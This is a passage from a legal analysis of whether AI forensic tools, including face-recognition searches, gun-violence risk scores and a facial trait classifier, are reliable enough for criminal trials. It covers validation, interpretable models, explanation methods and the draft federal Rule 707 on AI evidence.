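If the robber is also in the database and the program finds that photograph, police will have 11 names, one of them correct. A name picked at random from the list would have a 9 per cent chance of being right. If the robber is in the database in only half of such searches, the chance falls to about one in 21. Searching a fingerprint database multiplies the chances of error in the same way.

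This calculation treats all 11 people alike, which underrates good software. Given a clear photograph, such software usually scores the right person well above everyone else, so the first name deserves far more confidence than the eleventh. But the still from the robbery is poor, and the examiner passed over three people with higher scores. Before Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Michigan, an examiner similarly chose the ninth candidate on a list of 243, according to Argueta and colleagues.

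The search in the robbery case had no threshold, so the program would have returned its 20 highest-scoring names even if the robber had never held a licence. NIST (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and one with a threshold "identification", and a judge could usefully make the same distinction.

A threshold would help, but it is hard to choose one that works for every search. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger with a very high score, and a poor picture can lower the right person's score. NIST found that, for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person's score was so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable.

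Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, propose another check, which uses other photographs of the top-ranked person. If that person is the one in the police picture, the other photographs should also rank near the top. If the likeness came from something incidental, such as a beard, an expression or the lighting, they should rank much lower. In a preliminary trial with good photographs, the person in the picture was in the database for half of the searches. When another photograph of the top-ranked person came second, the match was genuine about 85 per cent of the time. The finished classifier needs four stored photographs of the person, so it would not work for a driver with a single licence picture. But where police hold several pictures, a defence expert could ask where the others ranked.

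An error rate also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, searches for people who weren't in the database returned no false matches at a threshold of 3,500, but 5 per cent of them did at 2,010. A prosecutor who quoted the zero error rate would mislead the jury if police had used the lower threshold or none at all.

Even the zero is compatible with a substantial error rate in a larger database. For these searches the laboratory used custody-style pictures of its volunteers, of which it had 684. If it ran one search with each picture and saw no errors, the true rate could still have been about 0.4 per cent. If false matches increase in proportion to the size of the database, that rate would produce a false match in about 22 per cent of searches of ten million photographs. The real figure may be much lower, but this test could not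 establish that.

### Arrests as an answer key

Testers can usually be sure who is in a photograph, but they seldom know everyone who committed a crime. Developers of crime scores therefore tend to use arrests instead. Arrests are poor evidence of guilt because police sometimes arrest innocent people and never arrest many offenders.

Suppose a city has two districts with 10,000 residents each, and 100 people in each district commit a gun offence every year. Police patrol the north more heavily and arrest 40 of the offenders there, but only 20 in the south. A program that learns from these arrests estimates an average risk of 0.4 per cent in the north and 0.2 per cent in the south. The developers check its forecasts against the following year's arrests, find 40 and 20 again, and report that the program is perfectly calibrated, even though the true risk is 1 per cent in both districts.

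The error rates would be wrong too. The validation study would count the 80 unarrested offenders in the south as innocent, so it would record a false positive whenever the program correctly flagged one of them. It would also record a correct result whenever the program flagged someone whom police had wrongly arrested.

The score can also influence the arrests, as may have happened in Chicago if officers looked through the list for suspects. If police watch someone more closely because of a high score, some of the resulting arrests will make the score look more accurate than it is. The National Research Council found a similar problem in field studies of the polygraph. Many had no independent way to establish who was lying, and some included cases whose outcome the polygraph had affected. The council concluded that such studies probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy.

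Some outcome records depend less on whom police suspect. A serious gunshot wound usually leaves a hospital record whether or not police suspect anyone, so researchers can validate a forecast of who will be shot more easily than a forecast of who will shoot. Convictions are stronger evidence of offending than arrests, but courts can convict only people whom police or prosecutors have pursued. Developers can fairly reply that no complete record of offending exists and that arrests for serious violence are better evidence than arrests for minor offences, but if they validate a program against arrests, they can claim only that it predicts arrests.

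### When an old error rate no longer applies

In *Semrau*, a defendant charged with healthcare fraud wanted to use a lie detector as evidence. A company had used fMRI, a type of brain scan, to test whether Lorne Semrau's denials were truthful. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the judge who heard the evidence found the laboratory error rates impressive but the real-life rate "unknown". An article co-written by the company's chief executive warned that the researchers had tested only healthy adults who were not taking medication, and that the results might not hold outside the ages of 18 to 50. Semrau was 63. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction and the exclusion of the scan in *United States v. Semrau*.

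The same objection applies to a suspect-ranking tool whose developers tested it on people unlike the defendant. MacKenzie argues that courts should require risk scores to be validated on comparable populations. A gun-violence score developed in one city may be wrong in another where police make arrests differently, or in the same city after patrols or the pattern of shootings change.

In a face search, the biggest difference between the test and the case is often the quality of the picture. Cuellar and colleagues generated artificial faces, degraded them in controlled steps, and searched for each one in a set of 167. Blur and low resolution made the program miss more people who were in the set. False positives were much rarer than misses. They generally peaked when the pictures were close to their original quality, although low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many. Error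 rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women.

Those results come from one open program and a tiny database, so nobody should quote the error rates in a robbery trial. But the results do make it hard to defend a single error rate for all pictures. The expert in the robbery case would need results for dark, angled stills like the one police submitted. The National Physical Laboratory could not supply those, because its volunteers' pictures were generally sharp and well posed.

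A software update can also make old test results irrelevant. When a vendor retrains a neural network, its scores may fall on a different scale, so a threshold that once produced one false match in a million may produce many more or far fewer. The new version may well be better, but the prosecution would still have to show how often it errs.

### Are there standards for using it?

Face recognition has established testing standards, and the National Physical Laboratory followed two from the ISO/IEC series on biometric performance. But these standards govern laboratory tests, and much can go wrong later, when an officer crops the still, sets the length of the candidate list, or decides which candidates to pass on. In *Lynch*, the Florida drug case, none of the candidates had more than one star for confidence, according to *You Can See My Face, Why Can’t I?*, an article in a Columbia law journal.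 The analyst sent the officers only the first candidate's photograph and criminal history.

Roth suggests mandatory protocols like those for breath-alcohol machines. For a face search, a protocol could set a minimum image quality, forbid undocumented editing, and keep the examiner from seeing criminal records before choosing a candidate. If the police in the robbery case had such rules and followed them, the prosecutor's position would be much stronger.

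A prosecutor relying on the score would have fewer standards to cite, particularly if police staff adjust the rankings using their own intelligence, as they did in Chicago. It would then be unclear whether the jury was hearing the formula's result or an officer's opinion. For the trait classifier, the only standard may be the threshold the vendor chose.

### Whose acceptance counts?

How the three files fared under Frye would depend heavily on whom the judge counted as an expert. Those experts need not be unanimous, as a New York trial judge noted in *NY v. Vasquez* (2022).

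Vendors would accept all three tools, and the police departments that bought them probably would too, but the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *People v Williams* (2020) gives a strong reason to require wider acceptance. The case concerned FST, New York City's DNA program, which a state subcommittee of scientists had approved. The court called that approval an "insular endorsement" that could not replace scrutiny by the wider scientific community, and said that a program whose sole developer was also its sole user was "an invitation to bias". Support for a program should come from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance". The court also recognised that the program's secrecy had made it harder for the defendant to show that scientists disagreed about it. It ruled that the trial judge should have held a Frye hearing, but let the conviction stand because the other evidence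 was strong enough.

The phrase about professional interest would exclude too many people if read literally. The people who know most about face recognition often build it, sell it or advise companies that do. Kevin Bowyer, a co-author of both the line-up experiment and the study of missing offenders, sits on the advisory board of a face recognition company, yet has published some of the most useful evidence of the technology's risks. Chief Judge DiFiore, who agreed that FST needed a hearing, objected to the majority's dismissal of the subcommittee, an official body with highly qualified members. Two years later, in *People v. Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) wrote for the court that the method behind TrueAllele was generally accepted. A sensible reading of the two cases is that developers may give evidence of acceptance, but someone independent must also have examined the method.

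Police use of a tool does not establish that scientists accept it. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, warn courts not to mistake an AI model's popularity for dependability, and note that forensic AI has no single professional field whose agreement a judge could seek. For a face search, MacKenzie would ask researchers in biometrics or computer vision. In *People v. Carrington*, a 2018 California decision that MacKenzie discusses, even the prosecution's expert called the technology "in its infancy" and said that police did not rely on it alone to identify anyone. The software has improved so much since then that "in its infancy" is out of date.

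General acceptance also depends on the specific claim. Hardly any researchers would dispute that modern networks are good at finding similar faces in a large database, but that doesn't mean they accept the fourth result from a blurred still as proof of identity. Dwyer (2020), in *People v Reyes*, the New York burglary case, found no such agreement and knew of no judge in the state who had admitted a match at a criminal trial. The opinion did not rest on a hearing with expert witnesses, so a prosecutor with newer studies could ask another judge to reconsider the question.

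Criminologists might accept that recent involvement in violence predicts future involvement, but that would not mean they accept the person score's secret formula or its use to identify a gunman. The trait classifier would probably fail whichever independent scientists the judge consulted, because psychologists who study faces regard its premise as close to physiognomy. Unanimous support from a trade association of face-reading companies would not help. The Supreme Court explained in *Kumho Tire* that general acceptance within a field does not help show reliability when the field itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

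### Does the result answer the question in the case?

Even a reliable result must help the jury decide something in dispute, a requirement lawyers call "fit". The face search meets it, because the jury must decide whether the defendant is the person in the video. But the examiner could not present a similarity score of 90 as a 90 per cent chance that the defendant is the robber. The score measures how alike two pictures are on the program's own scale, while the chance depends on the other evidence and on how many other people would score as highly.

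The person score estimates whether someone will be involved in gun violence over a future period, perhaps as a victim, while the jury in the shooting trial must decide who fired outside the bar. Even an accurate forecast would provide no evidence of who committed this shooting, because the shooter could be someone else among the 400 or someone with no score. American courts also generally forbid prosecutors to argue that a defendant's character makes guilt more likely.

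The score would fit better at a bail or sentencing hearing, where a judge does consider future risk. Its accuracy would then be the main issue. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a secret risk score at sentencing as one factor among many.

The trait classifier has the worst fit. At best it detects a disposition, but the jury has to decide whether the defendant plotted a particular attack. The word "terrorist" could also badly prejudice jurors in a terrorism trial. Federal Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, and a likelihood ratio of 4 has little probative value. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) reports that the appeals court in *Semrau* relied on both Rule 702 and Rule 403.

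### Does a lead need less accuracy?

Police could answer most of these criticisms by saying that they never meant to use the results as proof. Courts set a much lower standard for investigative leads, and detectives follow up anonymous tips that are often wrong. A tool with many false positives can still help solve crimes if police can check its leads reliably and with little effort.

This is a good argument for some tools. A detective can investigate the 10 or 20 candidates from a face search, and one of them may be an offender whom police would never otherwise have found. But the trait classifier produces 200,006 leads in a search for eight people. At an hour per lead, about 100 officers would need a year to follow them up.

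The quality of the follow-up check on each lead matters as much as the number of leads. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate test for the patients it flags. The National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason for detailed investigation.

In *Reyes*, the software's report warned that the match was only a lead, and the detective followed it up well. The detective found photographs of the defendant's distinctive forearm tattoos in a police file and recognised the burglar in the security video from them. The tattoos were new evidence because a facial comparison does not consider them.

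A line-up is a much weaker check, because the witness looks for the same resemblance that the software has already selected for. Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 Notre Dame students. Each participant studied photographs of a man, took a one-minute break, and then viewed a line-up of six pictures, one at a time. In some line-ups, the researchers had replaced the man with the most similar stranger from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs.

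Participants picked the innocent lookalike about 8 per cent of the time when he came from the smallest database, 9 per cent when he came from the middle one, and 20 per cent when he came from the largest. Those who chose somebody from a line-up based on the largest database were also more confident than those who chose from one based on 5,000 photographs. When the culprit was present, participants picked him about 55 per cent of the time.

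These figures give a rough idea of how much a line-up adds to a face search. When the innocent man was a lookalike from the smallest database, a witness was 55 ÷ 8, or nearly seven, times as likely to pick the right man as to pick the innocent one. With a lookalike from the largest, the ratio was 55 ÷ 20, or less than three. If one person from the earlier list of 11, which included the robber, were chosen at random for a line-up and the witness picked that person, a ratio of three would raise the chance of having the right person only from 9 to about 23 per cent.

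The experiment was limited to eight target faces, all of Black men, and participants studied photographs for several minutes instead of glimpsing a criminal. The other five pictures in each line-up came from lower down the similarity ranking, so the lookalike may have stood out more than in a carefully designed police line-up. But police search databases that are hundreds or thousands of times larger, where closer lookalikes are likely.

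Indiana has responded to this danger with a law that took effect in 2026. Police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the person committed the crime. Under a rule like this, police can still follow a lead that is less accurate than proof must be, but they can't confirm a resemblance with a line-up that tests the same resemblance.

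### Likely outcomes

No court has ruled on these three files, so the outcomes in the table are analysis. The outcome for the face search is the hardest to predict. A judge who followed the approach in *Anderson* might admit the search and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination, especially if the vendor had good test results and the defence had a working copy of the program.

| File | Likely outcome under Daubert (analysis) | Likely outcome under Frye (analysis) | Facts that would change it |
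|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Probably excluded as proof of identity, because nobody has measured the error rate for such a poor still and a human choice from 20 candidates | Probably excluded, because researchers accept the software for finding candidates but not for proving identity from such a picture | Independent tests of the same version, with similar pictures, a database of similar size and examiners making the final choice |
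| Person score | Excluded as proof of the shooting, because it forecasts future involvement and relies on arrest data | Excluded, because acceptance of risk forecasting does not extend to identifying a gunman | Use at bail or sentencing instead of trial, with validation on comparable people and on outcomes that depend less on police attention |
| Trait classifier | Excluded on almost every factor, and for unfair prejudice | Excluded, because independent scientists reject its premise | Independent proof that faces reveal the trait and a false positive rate thousands of times lower, though the label would still not show that the defendant plotted the attack |

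## Would an interpretable model settle the matter?

Judges who rule on closed software have mostly asked whether outsiders can test it. *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), by law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both of Duke University, asks why police should use a model that nobody can follow in the first place. It calls for a strong presumption that any AI used in a criminal case, even to find a suspect, will be an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow from input to output.

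Publishing a neural network's weights does not make it interpretable. Adding an explanation afterwards, usually with a second program, does not either, because the original calculation remains just as obscure.

### The argument for a glass box

Garrett and Rudin's argument has five steps:

1. Defendants can make little use of the *Brady* disclosure rule, or of their Sixth Amendment rights to a competent lawyer and to confront witnesses, if no witness can account for the program's result.
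2. The Constitution forbids purposeful racial discrimination, but a government that uses an unreadable model can plausibly deny any such purpose.
3. Rule 702 requires a reliable application to the case at hand, and a model that is usually right may still have been wrong here.
4. Courts have tolerated black boxes because they assume that complex models are more accurate. For most criminal-justice data, they are not.
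5. The government therefore has little to gain from an opaque model, and should have to show something like a compelling interest before using one.

They allow for exceptions, such as a national security reason for keeping part of a model from the public, or a new system so accurate that no interpretable one can replace it.

The first step is open to challenge. *Brady* does not require police to choose a method that produces more evidence for the defence to see. Courts also routinely hear eyewitnesses, who cannot say how their brains recognise a face, so lawyers ask them about the light, the distance and the time that has passed. The fourth step matters more, because if a complex model is no more accurate than an interpretable one, there is little reason to use it, whatever the Constitution requires.

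### The short rule that matched COMPAS

Whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one depends on the data. Garrett and Rudin report that for data that fit in a spreadsheet, such as ages and arrest counts, most modern methods, including very simple ones, are about equally accurate. One theory is that chance plays a large part in who gets arrested again. If so, no model can predict very well, many different models do about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

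Their main example is COMPAS, the secret commercial risk score at issue in *Loomis*, which may use up to 137 inputs. A machine-learning program searched for a short rule to do the same job. The rule predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person:

- has more than three prior crimes;
- is 18 to 20 years old and male; or
- is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior crimes.

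It predicts no arrest for anyone else.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared rules of this kind with COMPAS on records that the news organisation ProPublica gathered in Broward County, Florida. The researchers repeatedly learned a rule from most of the records and tested it on the rest. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of arrest. On average, the rules were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference much smaller than the variation between tests.

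The comparison flatters the rules a little. The program learned them from Broward County's own records, while COMPAS's developers had not fitted it to those records. Garrett and Rudin also report that the county had apparently used COMPAS's parole score for pretrial decisions for years, instead of the version designed for that purpose, so the rules may have matched a tool that the county was misusing. But several other studies they cite also found that a few simple factors predict as well as COMPAS. (Rudin co-wrote many of these, including the one by Angelino and colleagues.)

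A defence lawyer can check the short rule against a client's file. Suppose a clerk enters four prior crimes instead of three for a 30-year-old man. The prediction changes from no to yes, and the man's lawyer can see the mistake and its effect. Criminal records have many such faults. Virginia's sentencing commission found that 45 per cent of the cases it examined did not record the defendant's gender. The rule's assumptions are also clear enough to dispute. It flags every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, but flags a 19-year-old woman only if she has more than three prior crimes.

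The rule is wrong about a third of the time, but no one could learn that just by reading it. Angelino and colleagues also report that both their rules and COMPAS had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people. The short rule does not use race, so only testing could expose this disparity.

### Can a face matcher be readable?

Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks are currently the best technique for images. They argue that a network can still reveal how it reaches its results, and cite a 2019 program that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. For example, it might match a woodpecker's red cap to the cap of a known species. The program was as accurate as competing black-box models. But *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this design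 works only for categories included in its training. A face search has to compare people who were not in the training data.

Ozturk and colleagues built a face matcher without that limit. It cuts each face into overlapping square patches, and a network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. The program compares every patch in picture A with every patch in picture B and adds up the results:

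similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) ÷ N

Here aᵢ is the list for one patch of A, bⱼ is the list for one patch of B, the dot stands for a measure of how closely the two lists agree, and N is a scaling factor. Because the total is a sum, an examiner can see how much each pair of patches contributed. If most of the similarity came from a beard, the defence could point that out.

The version with large patches averaged 95.69 per cent accuracy on seven sets of test photographs, compared with 95.28 and 95.09 per cent for two leading standard programs. This is better evidence for the glass-box view than the bird classifier is, because police use opaque networks for the same task.

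People can interpret the program only down to the level of the patch, though. A network with 65 million parameters still computes the numbers for each patch, and nobody can say why it found two noses alike. In the version with small patches, a patch's closest match in another picture of the same person was in the same position less than half the time, so the program doesn't simply compare nose with nose. The tests also used pairs of photographs, not searches of a large database.

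### Explanations made afterwards

A vendor that already sells an opaque network may prefer to add an explanation rather than rebuild the network. One common method changes the inputs, records how the score changes, and uses the results to give each input a share of the credit for the score.

The invented burglary tool gave person A a score of 0.40, based on three arrests, a home 2 km from the scene and a phone nearby. Removing the phone lowers the score to 0.08, so the phone seems to contribute 0.32. But setting the arrests to zero first lowers the score to 0.17, and removing the phone then lowers it to 0.03, a drop of only 0.14. A popular method called SHAP averages the phone's contribution over the possible orders of removal, which gives 0.23 if the distance stays fixed. All three figures are arithmetically correct, so opposing lawyers could each choose the one that helped their case.

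That tool has only three inputs and a known formula. Garrett and Rudin note that explanation methods for complex models regularly disagree, with no way to tell which is right. They add that explanations tend to be wrong on borderline decisions, where people need them most.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the result. Some programs trace each pixel's influence back through the network, and others cover up parts of the picture and record how the score changes. *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (Garrett, 2025), a set of slides for defence lawyers, reproduces an example from Rudin's work in which the heat map explaining why a network might label a photograph "husky" looks much the same as the one explaining why it might label the same photograph "flute".

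Ozturk and colleagues tested whether heat maps for face matching reflect what the network used. In the insertion test, they revealed a face gradually, starting with the parts the map marked as most important, and measured how quickly the similarity score rose. In the deletion test, they removed those parts first and measured how quickly the score fell. The table gives their results for one set of photographs.

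| Source of the map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random map, standard network | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| xSSAB, added afterwards | 0.660 | 0.481 |
| xFace, added afterwards | 0.787 | 0.282 |
| xCos, designed to be interpretable | 0.647 | 0.250 |
| Ozturk and colleagues' small-patch program | 0.822 | 0.199 |

xSSAB did no better than a random map on the insertion test. xFace did much better, but it must run the network 2,260 times to make one map, and its scores fell to chance for some pairs of photographs. xCos did poorly on insertion although its designers meant it to be interpretable, so a court should ask for a test of claims of interpretability too. The exact ranking deserves some caution because the methods explain different networks, and half-erased faces are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on.

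A third kind of explanation comes from the model itself. Vision-language models take pictures as input and produce text, so an examiner can ask one why two faces match. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models 200,000 pairs of photographs and asked for a similarity score and a reason. In one example, the model's reason included an oval face shape and high cheekbones, as a human examiner's might.

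The researchers then gave two models' scores to a third model, with and without the written reasons. The best combination had an error rate of 1.17 per cent without the reasons and 1.22 per cent with them, at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. The reasons may have been true, but they seem to have added almost no information to the scores. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that there is no correct explanation to check such reasons against. They also cite earlier work in which models referred to facial details that nobody could verify or that were not there. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise calls for explanations tied closely to visual evidence.

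At a strict threshold, which allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the best single model missed 21 per cent of true matches, while the specialised face programs missed about 6 per cent.

### Trust without understanding

In *From understanding to justifying* (2024), Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Forensic Institute argue that courts can do without such explanations. They defend computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a program's output if they have good grounds for thinking the process behind it is reliable. For example, someone can be justified in taking an umbrella because of a weather forecast without understanding any meteorology.

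Durán and colleagues look for three kinds of grounds. Technical grounds include tests on suitable data and careful software development. Scientific grounds are reasons to think the task is possible, such as the everyday fact that people can be told apart by their faces. Social grounds include peer review, agreed standards and certified examiners, and they point out that several of these are also *Daubert* factors.

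For a face comparison, the examiner collects pairs of photographs with lighting, angle and resolution like those in the case. Suppose 3 per cent of the same-person pairs get about the same similarity score as the suspect, but only 0.01 per cent of the different-person pairs do. The likelihood ratio is 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300. This partly answers the complaint that an average error rate is no guide to one blurred photograph, because the examiner measures performance on similarly blurred photographs. The method works only if the examiner notices which conditions matter. In a search of ten million photographs, about a thousand strangers could still be expected to get about the same score.

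Durán and colleagues do not think a high test score is enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang reported that a network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the criminals' photographs came from the authorities and the others from the web, and no sound theory links faces to crime. Durán and colleagues argue that an explanation would not have exposed these flaws, because the developers could have pointed to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose. This is a serious problem for the view that interpretability is enough, since a fully interpretable terrorist classifier could be just as worthless as Faception's.

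*Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* (Meltzer, 2024) supports the opposite view with the example of an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a woven mat a "manhole cover" with 99 per cent confidence. Nobody can retrace the classifier's ten billion operations to find out why, and Meltzer, a judge, concludes that a defendant could not meaningfully cross-examine such evidence. But people caught this mistake just by looking at the picture. Jurors could not catch a face search's mistake that way if it returned a convincing lookalike.

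Reliabilism is weakest when the vendor keeps its software secret. Durán and colleagues admit that some of the technical grounds for trust may then be missing, and suggest relying more on social ones, with human experts having a say in the result. This could reward vendors for secrecy. A state subcommittee approved FST, New York City's DNA program, but its approval did not expose the program's hidden step. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* offers a stricter version of reliabilism, in which trust is justified only if it comes from an assessment process that tends to judge trustworthiness correctly, so a vendor's study that could hardly have produced a bad result would not qualify.

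Durán and colleagues also accept that the law may demand more than justified belief. They write that their argument would be void if the European right to a fair trial required explainable methods.

### What a prosecutor would have to show

Garrett and Rudin want validation as well as interpretability, so both sides would reject an untested tool. The two sides disagree about a well-tested tool that nobody can interpret. The table applies each view to the three invented trials.

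| Evidence | Under the glass-box view | Under computational reliabilism |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | An interpretable matcher, or strong proof that none would do, and an account of what produced this match | Tests of the same version on similar stills, including the examiner's choice from the list |
| Person score | A readable formula, the defendant's own data and a validation study that others can repeat | Tests on comparable people, and evidence that the score can identify who committed a particular shooting |
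| Trait classifier | A readable model and proof that it works | Independent scientific grounds for thinking that faces reveal terrorists |

For the face search, Ozturk and colleagues' results make it harder for a prosecutor to argue that only an opaque program is accurate enough. A vendor could reply that nobody has shown that the patch method works on poor surveillance stills or in a database of millions. Under Garrett and Rudin's presumption, the government would have to prove that the difference matters.

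American courts are closer to reliabilism, though they often require less than Durán and colleagues would. In *Anderson*, the judges accepted tests in which the vendor's founder was heavily involved. Several states had restricted police face recognition by 2024, but Garrett and Rudin found none that required an interpretable program.

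## Should the federal rules be rewritten for AI output?

Rule 702 sets conditions for expert testimony, but when a prosecutor offers a program's output without calling an expert, it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the program is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, began studying AI in 2023 and wrote a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It published one version in 2025, rewrote it in 2026, and may now shelve it.

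### The witness who pressed the button

Suppose a police technician runs a still from a robbery through a face-search program and later tells the jury that the computer picked out the defendant. The technician may know nothing about how the program compares faces. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives face recognition as an example of evidence that could reach a jury through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

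A prosecutor may not need a live witness to authenticate a computer record, which means showing that the record is what the prosecutor claims it is. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that the record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. The standard for authentication is low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. A genuine printout from a face-search program can still identify the wrong person.

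Existing rules offer some protection. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, and a defence lawyer could object that the technician is giving such an opinion. The prosecutor could reply that the technician is only describing what appeared on a screen, not giving an opinion. The Justice Department argues that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department's representative on the committee added that judges can demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how the parties present evidence. Rule 611 does not require them to demand one, so the protection would vary between courtrooms.

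### From "machine-generated evidence" to "artificial intelligence"

Some committee members came to favour a rule because they doubted that judges could apply *Daubert* to machine learning. In late 2024 Judge Richard Sullivan said there might be no witness who could explain how a machine learns. In remarks quoted in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, he said this would not make the machine's output unreliable, but that the output could not go through "the traditional Daubert analysis".

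In June 2025 the Standing Committee, which oversees the evidence committee, voted to publish a draft rule, as Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported. The official text, published that August, would require "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's conditions when a party offers it without an expert and it would fall under that rule if a witness testified to it. The draft would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

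The committee held two hearings in January 2026. Five witnesses spoke at the first. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers as sceptical. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

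Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, would cover any computer printout. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who wants independent stress tests for forensic software, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

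The committee considered a redraft in May 2026. It has five parts:

- The side offering AI output without an expert witness must show that it meets the same four conditions as expert testimony, which the redraft copies out from Rule 702.
- To show this, that side must ordinarily provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may accept other proof that the data, the method and its application are sound.
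- The evidence is admissible only if the other side has had reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond.
- The rule does not apply to facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.
- AI means a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

The definition comes from a 2020 statute and depends on what a system does, not how complex it is. It would therefore cover the invented burglary tool, with its four published numbers, and the short rule that matched COMPAS. Face searches, scores for named people and trait classifiers would almost certainly qualify too, since each makes a prediction or recommends someone for attention.

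The Justice Department objected that the definition differs from its own, and that many technologies common in court combine AI with ordinary software. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, suggested a way to separate the two. Police use Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones, and a plain copy may not need an expert. If police feed the copy into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers who knows whom, the tool is doing an expert's work, and Owens thinks a judge should examine its reliability.

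### Does the expert have to face the jury?

The committee had three versions of the redraft to choose from. Under Version One, an expert would always have to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. Version Two, which members preferred and whose terms appear above, would allow other proof in exceptional cases. Under Version Three, an expert would also have to testify at the trial, where the other side could cross-examine them.

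Under Version Two, a prosecutor's expert might satisfy the judge at a pretrial hearing, perhaps with a written statement, and then not testify at trial. Jurors could then be given a result without hearing anyone questioned about it. The committee acknowledges this concern in its draft explanatory note. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

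That warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination. A lawyer could ask an expert why the defendant was fourth on the list, or how often the program fails on dark pictures, but the jury would learn neither from a general warning. The defence could call its own expert, if it can afford one. Version Three would protect defendants better, but it would require a live expert even for a tool whose accuracy nobody seriously disputes. It would also make Rule 707 largely redundant, because Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert testifies.

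This is also why some critics of the 2025 draft thought it would make matters worse. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Both may be right, since lawyers can already try to offer AI output without an expert, and more might do so if a rule set out how. The committee replies that lawyers will ordinarily be unable to meet the redraft's conditions without an expert.

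### The checks in the committee's note

Judges use committee notes as guidance, although only the text of a rule binds them. The note to the redraft lists five things a judge would usually consider. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented robbery trial, in which an examiner chose the fourth of 20 candidates from a search of ten million licence photographs.

| Check in the note | What the prosecutor would need (analysis) |
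|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are good enough, and whether the training data represent the population in the case | Evidence that the program was trained on enough faces like the defendant's |
| Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances | Tests with dark, angled stills and a very large database |
| What records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output | The original still, any edits, the software version and all 20 candidates |
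| Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the other side have access to it | Outside tests of the version that police used, and a working copy for the defence |
| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why the process works | The kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose |

The check on records has no direct counterpart among the five *Daubert* factors. It would give judges a reason to exclude a search that nobody can reconstruct, even if the program is accurate on average. It would have been useful to Francisco Arteaga's lawyers, who sought the edited images and the other candidates in the New Jersey robbery case.

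The check on independent evaluation also gives outside testing more prominence than the Third Circuit did in *Anderson*, where it let the defence raise the developer's role in cross-examination. But the check is only something to consider, so a judge could find that nobody independent had tested a program and still admit its output.

The committee also warns of "function creep", the use of a process for an unintended purpose. Chicago's heat list is a good example, if officers did look for offenders with a model meant to predict homicide victims.

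### A process that nobody can explain

The note's most important passage for opaque classifiers covers AI whose results nobody can explain. The committee advises that "in most cases" a judge should find that the side offering such output has not proved the method reliable. To overcome this, that side must use an expert to show how the system was trained, and must establish that the process has a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

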